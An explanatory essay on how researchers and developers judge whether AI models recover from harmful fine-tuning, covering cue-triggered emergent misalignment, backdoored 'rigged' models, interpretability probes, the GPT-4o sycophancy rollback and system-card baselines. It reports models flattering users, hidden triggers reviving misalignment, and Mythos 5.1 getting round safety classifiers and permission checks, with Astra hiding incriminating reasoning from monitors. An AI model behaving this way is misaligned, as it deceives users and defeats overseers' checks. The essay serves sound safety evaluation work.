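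Another experiment mixed 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography with 3,000 harmless examples. All 90 questions asked for the answer in an unusual format. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a prompt used that format. The researchers then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven gave that name in at most 1% of answers when there was no system prompt. With the training instruction, the rate was close to 100%, so inoculation had made the behaviour more reliable for anyone who found the cue. The opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, also brought the name back in many answers. With a second inoculation prompt, only close paraphrases of it worked as cues.

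Even an innocent explanation for the bad data can become a cue for misaligned answers. Betley and colleagues trained models on insecure code that users requested for teaching purposes, and found no emergent misalignment. When Dubiński and colleagues tested such models with a classroom-style prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, but GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time.

Anthropic's training differed in two ways that may explain its better results. Its models learned from answers they had written themselves and reasoned in writing before answering. Dubiński and colleagues tested each difference with inoculated training on wrong trivia answers, using the inoculation prompt as the cue. GPT-4.1 had a misalignment rate of 21.6% after training on another model's answers and 11.6% after training on its own. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training answers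 included written reasoning. But it fell to 6.3% when the researchers generated answers with reasoning and then deleted the reasoning, so the reasoning text accounts for only about a fifth of the improvement.

Anthropic's tests didn't include the inoculation prompt. The reduction of 75% to 90% therefore describes behaviour without the most obvious cue.

### Prompt length and answer length

Repair data and test prompts can differ in length as well as content, and length alone may change the results. Rao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to repair the model almost instantly, and it stayed aligned when the risky training resumed, so a researcher could easily have reported a fast and durable repair.

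The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the second round of risky training made the model misaligned again. They conclude that the difference in length largely explained the rapid recovery. The experiment is stronger evidence about whether the recovery lasts than about how quickly it happens, since the model still recovered soon after the safe training began. We don't know whether length affected Wang and colleagues' 120-example repair, but a repair study can rule out this effect by using safe answers as long as the harmful ones.

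*When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) found that much of the disagreement between studies about mixing harmless data into harmful training came from how they tested for misalignment. Lengthening the prompts substantially changed the measured misalignment in Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights. Adding a cue also lengthens a prompt, so some of the difference that Dubiński and colleagues measured could come from length.

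Mai and Kaczér's experiments separate the two explanations. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 examples of bad security, legal or medical advice and added one harmless example after every five. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) had found that such mixing reduces emergent misalignment while still letting a model learn its intended task. Mai and Kaczér then put a sentence in front of each question. For the security model, the user might mention changing the company's passwords or, in the matched everyday version, reorganising recipe cards.

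| Test prompt | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added sentence | 1.9% | 2.9% | 5.6% |
| Everyday sentence | 1.1% | 1.7% | 11.7% |
| Sentence about the training subject | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |

The second and third rows use prompts of similar length, so length can't explain most of the effect. It may explain a little of it in the medical case, where the everyday sentence doubled the rate. (The first row is only roughly comparable because it also includes versions of the questions with special formatting.)

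Some answers may also be counted as emergent misalignment when the model is only doing what it learned to do. For example, if a user mentions a stomach ache and then says they feel bored, the medical model may give bad advice about the stomach ache. Mai and Kaczér therefore repeated the analysis without prompts that could be read as requests for advice on the training subject. The rates fell only slightly, to 17.0%, 35.9% and 52.4%.

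The study covers only one small model and one judge, and insecure code caused little misalignment in that model even without any defence. It therefore confirms the general pattern but not the specific results for code.

### How much a small rate matters

Dubiński and colleagues accept that the interventions help. Misalignment fell both with and without the cue, and with 10,000 chats, GPT-4o's rate was 0.41%, compared with 65% for the coding-style prompts in the original experiments. Those prompts may have been worded differently, but the improvement is still very large. The 0.41% rate would also pass an equivalence test with a two-percentage-point margin. For this intervention, returning to baseline on the standard test was only slightly misleading.

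The standard test was much more misleading in Mai and Kaczér's experiments. In the medical case, adding harmless data cut misaligned answers by 84% on the standard test but by only 23% with the cue. Part of this gap may be an artefact, since about 40% of the undefended models' cued answers were incoherent and were excluded from the calculation. But with the cue, the model trained with harmless data still gave misaligned answers more than half the time, so it had clearly not recovered.

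The harm also depends on how often users' prompts contain the cue. A company that fine-tunes a model on code probably wants it for coding, so nearly every real prompt could contain something like the coding cue, and the relevant rate is the one measured with the cue. The cue would appear far less often in prompts to a general chatbot with few coding users.

A stronger objection to testing with cues is that the tester has to guess them. Dubiński and colleagues think a developer who doesn't know what the bad data looked like is unlikely to guess correctly, and searching every possible prompt may be impractical. Their results include cues that few people would have tried, such as an instruction to do the opposite. Passing tests with some cues is therefore only weak evidence that a model would behave well with an untested one.

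### Choosing cues from the training data

Developers often know what the training data looked like, and researchers in repair studies always do. Both can look for features that accompany the bad answers and are rare elsewhere, such as a subject, a system prompt, an output format or a description of the user's situation.

Mai and Kaczér collected the last of these automatically. Their rule takes the sentences before the first request in a training prompt and keeps the result if it has 6 to 60 words. This produced 358 to 783 different sentences for each of their three datasets. They used the sentences in a defence called ContextLift, which copies harmless training examples and adds one of the collected sentences to each copy. This trains the model on the context of the bad data together with good answers.

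With the same total amount of harmless data, ContextLift reduced the cued rates from 18.9%, 41.9% and 58.2% to 2.6%, 6.1% and 12.8%. On the standard test, the medical model scored 6.0% with ContextLift and 5.6% with ordinary harmless data. That test would have ranked the two defences in the wrong order. (Neither makes the model safe, since it still gives bad medical advice nearly 99% of the time when asked for medical advice.)

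The same rule could supply test cues. Each cue needs an everyday sentence of similar length as a control, and the original model should receive both, in case it also reacts badly to the subject. The effect left by the training and repair is then:

cue effect = (repaired with cue − repaired with control) − (original with cue − original with control)

If the original model gives no misaligned answers in either case, the security, legal and medical models trained with ordinary harmless data have cue effects of 17.8, 40.2 and 46.5 points. The test shouldn't include sentences used in the repair, because a model may have learned to handle those sentences but not similar ones.

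When developers suspect that some data is bad but don't know which, they can draw cues at random from the whole training set. If a tenth of the sentences come from bad examples, 30 random cues have a 96% chance of including at least one. If only 1% do, developers need about 320 cues for the same chance.

Each cue also needs enough answers to detect misalignment. If 18.9% of answers are misaligned, 15 independent answers have a 95% chance of including at least one, but at 0.41% it takes about 730. Thirty cues would then require nearly 22,000 answers, which is feasible for a small model but would take a lot of compute for long agentic tasks.

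Sentences about the user's situation don't capture every feature of the training data that needs testing. Mai and Kaczér's rule found no such sentences in a dataset of contract clauses, and it would miss the Python-string format that Dubiński and colleagues used. Testers have to add system prompts and output formats separately, along with reworded and opposite versions of any inoculation prompt. Outside testers usually can't see the training data, so they depend on the developer to disclose it or run these tests.

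## Measurements inside recovered models

Most of the tests so far score a model's answers. Researchers who have the model's weights can also examine the calculations behind those answers. Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token and passes them to the next layer. An internal measurement either reads these numbers or alters them and records how the answers change. Researchers could use such measurements to detect that a repaired model still differs from the original, before a cue or further training makes the difference visible in its answers.

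Reading activations shows what information is present, but not whether the model uses it. Altering them is a better test of cause and effect.

### The toxic persona after correction

Wang and colleagues, who repaired a misaligned GPT-4o with 120 examples of secure code, also studied its activations. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to express the activations at a middle layer as a combination of a few "features" from a dictionary of 2.1 million. Each feature is a fixed pattern of numbers that researchers can add to or subtract from the activations.

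The researchers compared each feature's average strength before and after training on bad data and picked the 1,000 that had risen most. They then added each one to the original GPT-4o as it generated text. One of the most effective features is normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this "toxic persona" feature made the original model give malicious answers, and subtracting it made misaligned models behave better, so it is probably one cause of the misalignment.

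After Wang and colleagues corrected the insecure-code model with health advice, its behaviour recovered almost fully, but the toxic persona feature remained above its baseline level. They don't mention this happening after correction with secure code. This supports their suggestion that correction on an unrelated subject leaves more of the original damage in place, but both corrections started from the same damaged model, and other models may respond differently.

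The toxic persona feature also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the misalignment score was still 0%. This rise could be an early warning or a false alarm. Dubiński and colleagues' results with the coding cue make an early warning seem more likely, although their mixtures contained no good code.

The toxic persona is also only part of what changes. OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the features whose activations fall most after training on bad advice. The feature that fell furthest is normally strongest at the start of the assistant's turn. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. In a repaired model, the toxic persona could be back at baseline while this assistant feature is still too weak.

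### Words behind a refusal

Yang and colleagues built the DANGERLENS probe to look inside their pairs of Qwen1.5 models. The two copies in each pair had nearly identical refusal scores, but the one with a history of harmful training usually became unsafe faster when such training resumed.

The probe translates activations into words. For each layer, the researchers estimate how a small change in its activations would affect the last layer, averaged over 1,000 samples of ordinary text. They use this estimate to map the layer's activations to the last layer. The model's output step then ranks every token in its vocabulary, and the probe keeps the top 20. Yang and colleagues did this for 800 harmful prompts, at four points in each answer, and averaged the results over layers between 45% and 90% of the way through the network.

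A judge model then scores each word. It receives the prompt, the hazard category and the word, but not the model or layer the word came from. It first checks whether the word names a concrete harm relevant to the prompt. In a second pass it classifies the word's role, for instance as a harmful goal, a means of causing harm, recognition of a danger, or a safety measure. Only goals and means count towards the total.

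The table shows how many more such words per list of 20 appeared in the copy with the harmful history.

| Hazard category | 0.5 billion weights | 4 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | −0.025 | +0.193 | +0.071 |
| Self-directed harm | +0.020 | +0.103 | +0.149 |
| Exploitation | +0.045 | +0.106 | +0.139 |
| Privacy abuse | +0.099 | +0.143 | +0.111 |
| Cyber abuse | +0.101 | +0.183 | −0.066 |
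| Economic wrongdoing | +0.168 | +0.070 | +0.134 |
| Deceptive influence | +0.109 | +0.022 | +0.083 |
| Identity-targeted abuse | +0.055 | +0.029 | −0.093 |
| Average | +0.072 | +0.106 | +0.066 |

The largest average gap, 0.106, amounts to one extra harmful word in every nine or ten lists. The difference reverses for physical harm in the smallest model, and for cyber abuse and identity-targeted abuse in the largest.

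The size of the gap also depends on the translation method. Yang and colleagues repeated the measurement on one training run per size. When they skipped the projection step and applied the output step directly, the gap was 0.052 for the 4-billion-weight model and vanished for the smallest model. When they used one shared projection for both copies, the 4-billion-weight gap rose to 0.302. The shared-projection result rules out separate projections as the only cause of the gap. But because the gap varies almost sixfold with the method, it isn't a precise measure of how different the two copies are.

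It is also unclear what the words mean for safety. When a user asked how to lie on a job application, the 4-billion-weight model refused. "Misleading" still appeared in 4 of its 72 lists for that prompt, and the judge model classed the word as a harmful goal. But a model that refuses because the request is deceptive would presumably also need to represent deception. Human annotators confirmed 107 of 110 explicit hazard words as concrete harms, but they checked only relevance, and the judge model alone sorted words into roles.

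Even a perfect classification wouldn't show that the model was inclined to help. A pharmacist who knows which doses are lethal is better at preventing poisonings. Yang and colleagues also distinguish understanding a hazard from assisting with it. Readable hazard words would be a sign of failure for unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge, but they are at most a reason to test further after a repair meant to restore refusals.

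### Pushing a model until it complies

Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, altered activations to see how close a refusing model was to complying. They trained rigged versions of three small safety-trained models. The rigged versions refuse harmful requests as usual, but comply when someone adds a particular pattern to the activations at one middle layer. The pattern is only 6% as large as the typical activations there.

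To compare the models, the researchers searched for small changes to the activations that would make each one start its answer with "Sure, here is". Their Latent Vulnerability Score relates the loss of safety to the size of the change:

score = (harmlessness before − harmlessness after) / log(1 + size of change)

An answer that becomes safer counts as zero, and a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The reported score is the median over all prompts. In this table, the first number in each cell is for the original model and the second for the rigged one.

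| Measurement | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to plain requests | 0%, 0% | 2%, 0% | 13%, 5% |
| Latent Vulnerability Score | 0.22, 0.56 | 0.23, 0.71 | 0.08, 0.22 |
| Harmful answers after an optimised change | 3%, 54% | 9%, 86% | 48%, 82% |
| Harmful training steps until 80% of answers are harmful | 10, 5 | 16.7, 5 | 25, 5 |

The rigged models look at least as safe as the originals on plain requests, but their vulnerability scores are 2.5 to 3.1 times higher. Random changes of the same size produced harmful answers to at most 12% of prompts.

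Reading the activations didn't reveal how easily the rigged models' refusals could be overturned. Jiang and colleagues trained a classifier on each original model's activations to tell refusals from compliant answers, and it gave the rigged version practically the same scores. This makes sense because the rigged models really were refusing, and the classifier was trained only to detect refusal.

People who can't edit activations could also exploit the weakness. An automated search for jailbreak text succeeded on 52% of requests to the rigged Llama model and 16% of requests to the original, though each model was tested on only 25 requests.

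Jiang and colleagues built the weakness deliberately and tested the layer where they had put it, so the study proves only that such models can exist. They also checked four released safety-trained models and found no large difference between the effects of targeted and random changes. The clearest case was Qwen2.5-7B, which complied with 16 of 60 requests after a targeted change and 8 after a random one.

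The undamaged originals are imperfect reference points. Qwen 2.5 3B gave harmful answers to 48% of prompts after an optimised change, so a repaired version that matched it exactly would be just as vulnerable. A low vulnerability score also doesn't always mean that a model is safe, since openly harmful models have no safety left to lose and therefore score near zero.

### Removed or only suppressed

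Wang and colleagues' results don't show whether a repair removes the cause of misalignment or only suppresses it. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) proposes a test to distinguish the two.

Nadaf located a "persona" component in Qwen2.5-14B before any bad training. Nadaf gave the model identical answers after two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. Since the answers were the same, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. When Nadaf added this component to the untouched model, up to 45.4% of its answers became misaligned, while a random pattern of the same size had no effect within the range where answers stayed coherent.

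The test then works in three steps:

1. Edit the model's weights to remove the component.
2. Add the component back to the activations in increasing doses, and record the dose at which the model starts to favour misaligned answers.
3. Extract the component again from the edited model and check whether it has re-formed.

If the edit had removed the disposition, the model should need a larger dose and respond less steeply. The edited model switched to preferring misaligned answers at the same dose as the unedited one, 15% of the typical activation size, and its response was no less steep. About 97% of the re-extracted component lay in the part of the activations that the edit was meant to clear. Nadaf concludes that the edit suppressed the disposition without removing it. An instruction resembling an inoculation prompt also brought back the preference for misaligned answers, at the one dose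 tested.

The unchanged dose is weaker evidence than it looks. The edit stops certain layers from writing the component into the activations, but the test adds it directly, and later layers can still read it. The re-formed component is stronger evidence. Nadaf measured the model's preference between prewritten aligned and misaligned answers for this test, not the answers it would write, and tried only one way of choosing which weights to edit.

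The component was present before the bad training, so a repair that returned this model exactly to its original state would leave the component in place and fail the removal test. Restoring the internal baseline would therefore not remove the cause.

When Nadaf blocked the component throughout training on bad financial advice, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour it was trained on. Blocking it only while an already misaligned model generated answers removed about a third of the misalignment. The component seems to matter more for developing misalignment than for expressing it, though the later intervention may have been weaker.

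### A loss pattern that hardly changes

Some researchers report much closer internal agreement after a repair. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* that fine-tuning moves safety behaviour to less influential parts of a model without erasing it. This fits Guo and colleagues' explanation for fast recovery.

Their method makes harmful text less likely while limiting changes that would hurt the model's performance on its new task. To check the result on Qwen 2.5 7B, they measured the loss (how badly the model predicts the text) on each example in a harmful set. The restored model's losses correlated 0.996 with the original's, so examples that were hard for one model to predict were also hard for the other.

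This near-perfect correlation can't show that restoration undid the damage, because the damage had barely lowered it. The damaged model's losses already correlated 0.994 with the original's, even though it gave harmful answers 24.7% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. Restoration cut that rate to 1.5% but changed the correlation by only 0.002.

Correlation does not change when every example's loss shifts by the same amount. If three harmful texts had losses of 8, 9 and 10 before fine-tuning and 5, 6 and 7 afterwards, the correlation would be 1, even though the model had become much more likely to write all three. Bach and colleagues take the high correlation in damaged models as evidence that the safety mechanism survived. It may be, but we would also expect a high correlation if the losses mainly reflected how predictable each text's wording is.

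Bach and colleagues' other tests suggest a less complete recovery. The restored Llama 3.1 8B had a recovered fraction of 0.93 on plain harmful requests, but 0.50 when they forced it to begin its answers with a few words that weren't a refusal. With those forced openings, the attack success rate was 47.4% for the original model, 78.4% for the damaged one and 63.0% for the restored one.

### Choosing an internal baseline

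An internal measurement, like a behavioural test, should distinguish the damaged model from the original. Researchers can also test whether the measured feature affects the model's answers by altering it and comparing the effect with that of a random change of equal size.

The measurement loses much of its value once a repair trains on it. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) restores safety by making a model's activations on harmful prompts resemble those of a safer version, created by removing neurons linked to abilities such as reasoning. This is a reasonable training method, but a close match afterwards mostly shows that the training worked. The earlier work on training against probes also found that a model can learn to satisfy a fixed internal measurement while still giving harmful answers. A different measurement, or a behavioural test that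 played no part in the repair, would be better evidence.

Setting an equivalence margin is harder still, because nobody knows how much harm corresponds to 0.1 extra words in a list of 20. In the DANGERLENS results, the internal gap and the gap in attack success after 200 new harmful examples were both largest for the 4-billion-weight model and smallest for the 7-billion-weight one. This only hints at a link, because three models would fall into the same order by chance one time in six, and the order was different after 800 examples.

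## Release reports and rollbacks of deployed systems

Companies that run models for the public also use baselines, usually the version already in service. Their release and incident reports describe real users and decisions, which the experiments above can't. But the companies choose what to test and publish, and they usually change several things at once.

### An update that flattered its users

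On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, with an updated version. The update was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

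The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to GPT-4o's reinforcement learning. It also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment is that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing the changes one at a time wouldn't confirm this, because they may interact, and even three changes can be combined in eight ways.

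Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of people using the old one. The new version did well in this direct comparison with the baseline. However, such tests include thumbs ratings, which the update's training had rewarded, and a model trained to please users will tend to get good ratings from them.

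Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But none of OpenAI's release tests tracked sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered malicious users. OpenAI relied on the positive results and released the model.

By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the update had gone wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

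### What the rollback established

Researchers have to show that a repaired model behaves like the original, but a rollback restores the original itself. The recovered fraction is then 1 by construction, as long as the system prompt and everything else around the model are also restored. The rollback therefore removed whatever sycophancy the update had added.

OpenAI described the earlier version's behaviour as "more balanced", but neither account gives a sycophancy score for it. The release process hadn't included a sycophancy test, so it had produced no baseline score to return to. OpenAI also had reasons to doubt that the earlier version was free of sycophancy. Its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and after the rollback the company was still testing fixes and revising its training methods.

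A simple test could have measured how much the model still favoured the user's own ideas after the rollback. Researchers could describe the same bad business plan as either the user's own or a stranger's, and count how often the model praises it in each case. If the earlier version praised the user's own plan 10 percentage points more often than the stranger's, and the updated version praised it 30 points more often, the rollback would remove 20 points of favouritism and leave 10.

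OpenAI said it would let problems with deception, hallucination or personality block a release even when A/B results look good, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes invite volunteers to try a model early. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, which would fill the most obvious gap. But if OpenAI only checked that each new model was no more sycophantic than the restored GPT-4o, a model could pass while being just as sycophantic.

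### Why roll back first

Restoring the earlier version was still the right decision. OpenAI could do it without knowing which change had caused the problem, and then investigate properly. Engineers often handle software outages in the same order, and Willison (2025) compares the company's second account to a good outage postmortem.

The earlier version had already been in public use, so its faults were more likely to be known. A newly trained fix would have had no such record and would have gone through the same tests that had just missed the problem. Delay can also do a lot of harm at this scale. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so if a behaviour seriously harmed one user in a million each week, 500 people would be harmed during each week spent training a fix.

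The system prompt change was even quicker, but it was new and lightly tested. With a rollback, users lose whatever the update improved. A rollback is also a poor choice when the earlier version has a serious fault of its own.

Developers who publish a model's weights can't roll back the release, because they can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. They have to choose the right baseline before the release.

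### Three baselines for Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 4 November. According to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it made the model by giving the predecessor, Kimi K3, much more post-training (the later stages of training that turn a general text model into a useful assistant).

The model's hacking ability rose with the extra training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the rise to security material in two of the later training stages, removed that material and kept the general coding tasks. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered their data from the start of training.

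Moonshot measured the effect on its own benchmark, built from recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. It gets three attempts at each task. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these scores:

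| Compared with | Score | Kimi K3.1 Pro (81.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| A version trained without the removals | 90.5% | 9.5 points lower |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% | 4.7 points lower |
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% | 47.7 points higher |

To judge whether removing the data worked, the right comparison is with the version that kept it. Kimi K3 is the better baseline for someone who wants to know how much more dangerous Moonshot's open models have become, and by that measure the score more than doubled. The recovered fraction combines the two:

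recovered fraction = (90.5 − 81.0) / (90.5 − 33.3) = 0.17

So removing the data undid about a sixth of the increase.

Moonshot had a different goal. It aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). By Moonshot's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro meets that goal because it scores below DeepSeek's model and, the company says, remains behind the best closed models. This rule limits how much any single release adds to what attackers already have, but the permitted level rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger model.

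The benchmark also seems to be very small. All four scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 21, namely 19, 18, 17 and 7. If there were 21 tasks, removing the data cost the model just two of them. Suppose the removal did nothing and two tasks came out differently by luck. Both would go against the filtered model one time in four. The ten-task lead over Kimi K3 is much harder to explain by chance. (A benchmark of 42 tasks would fit the scores too, and would make the effect of the removal four tasks.)

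Kimi K3 was already good at hacking for an open model. NIST, the US standards agency, scored it at 32% on a different hacking test, ExploitBench, ahead of the open model that had been the most capable at hacking as of June 2026. Bringing Kimi K3.1 Pro fully back to Kimi K3's level would therefore have restored a baseline that was itself a recent high. Judging whether 81% is acceptable in a model that anyone can download requires a fixed limit, and none of the three comparisons provides one.

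### Predecessors and thresholds in system cards

Some laboratories set fixed limits and report on them in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) places the model at the company's "Critical" level for hacking. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards because Astra reached this level, regardless of how it compared with earlier models.

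For most other safety results, OpenAI uses the predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the baseline. It reports that Astra performed "on par with or better than" Sol across all safety evaluations. On one prompt-injection test, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23%, which cuts the failure rate by a factor of 18. If each attempt had a 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would still have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. OpenAI's separate jailbreak test for persistent attackers counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt.

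The Astra card gives 95% confidence intervals for one set of jailbreak tests and describes a decline on hateful image requests as not statistically significant. In its April card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI said the same of most declines from GPT-5.4 Thinking and called the two models "on par". Neither statement comes with an equivalence margin, so a reader can't tell how large a decline would still count as on par. Lower scores also need investigating, as the GPT-5.5 card shows. OpenAI traced a hateful-content score of 0.868 to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow.

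A predecessor can also be an unfairly easy baseline. For Astra's fixed jailbreak test, OpenAI used prompts that attacker models had written to defeat earlier GPT models, so it says the earlier models' lower scores are expected. If two equally safe models each fail on a random 10% of prompts, and testers keep only the prompts that defeated the older model, the older model will fail on all of them and the newer one on about 10%. Half of OpenAI's prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data. This tests whether Astra's resistance carries over to a new attacker, but it doesn't remove the older models' disadvantage.

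The baseline can change between cards. In the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI notes that scores for earlier models come from their latest versions and may differ from those published at launch. The Astra card adds that tests and graders also change, and warns against comparing its results with most older cards. Retesting the older and newer models together makes each comparison fairer, but it leaves outsiders without a continuous record that would show a slow decline.

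Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, also uses both kinds of reference. Anthropic judges that the model meets its CB-1 threshold, meaning it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model falls below CB-2, the ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons.

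The same card describes Mythos 5.1 as slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, but better than Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. All three are recent Anthropic models, so the company could have reported either a decline or an improvement by comparing Mythos 5.1 with only one of them.

An overall comparison can also hide a decline in one area. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 performed similarly to previous models on general safety tests but responded worse in some respects to users discussing suicide and self-harm. Changes to the system prompt on the company's chat site largely dealt with these problems.

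Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as very low, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". The comparison alone would have made Sonnet 5 look like a failure, while the absolute rating alone would have hidden the increase in risk.

Fixed thresholds still depend on good tests. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive because the test seems to have become too easy and uses simulated people.

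### Evidence from real use

Monitoring a deployed model can reveal failures too rare for most tests to catch. During internal use, Anthropic found cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launched helper agents with those checks turned off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. At a rate of 0.01%, a test with 320 requests would have a 3% chance of including at least one such case.

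Comparing these rates between releases is difficult because the users and their tasks change. OpenAI reduced this problem for Astra with a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But some of that difference could come from the monitor. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely to write incriminating information in its reasoning. If the monitor relied on that reasoning and caught half as large a share of Astra's violations as of Sol's, the two models could have misbehaved equally often.

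Outsiders can rarely check such figures because the tests and data are usually private. Nearly three weeks after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the test incorrectly. OpenAI deserves credit for the correction, but a reader of the original card would have had little chance of finding the mistake.

Developers can also run their own controlled experiments, as OpenAI did for GPT-5 to test a training method that rewards safe and helpful answers instead of teaching the model only when to refuse. OpenAI reported better safety both in these experiments and in a comparison of GPT-5 with an older model, o3. The comparison with o3 was closer to what customers would experience, but the two models differed in much more than their safety training, so the controlled experiments are better evidence that the new method caused the improvement.
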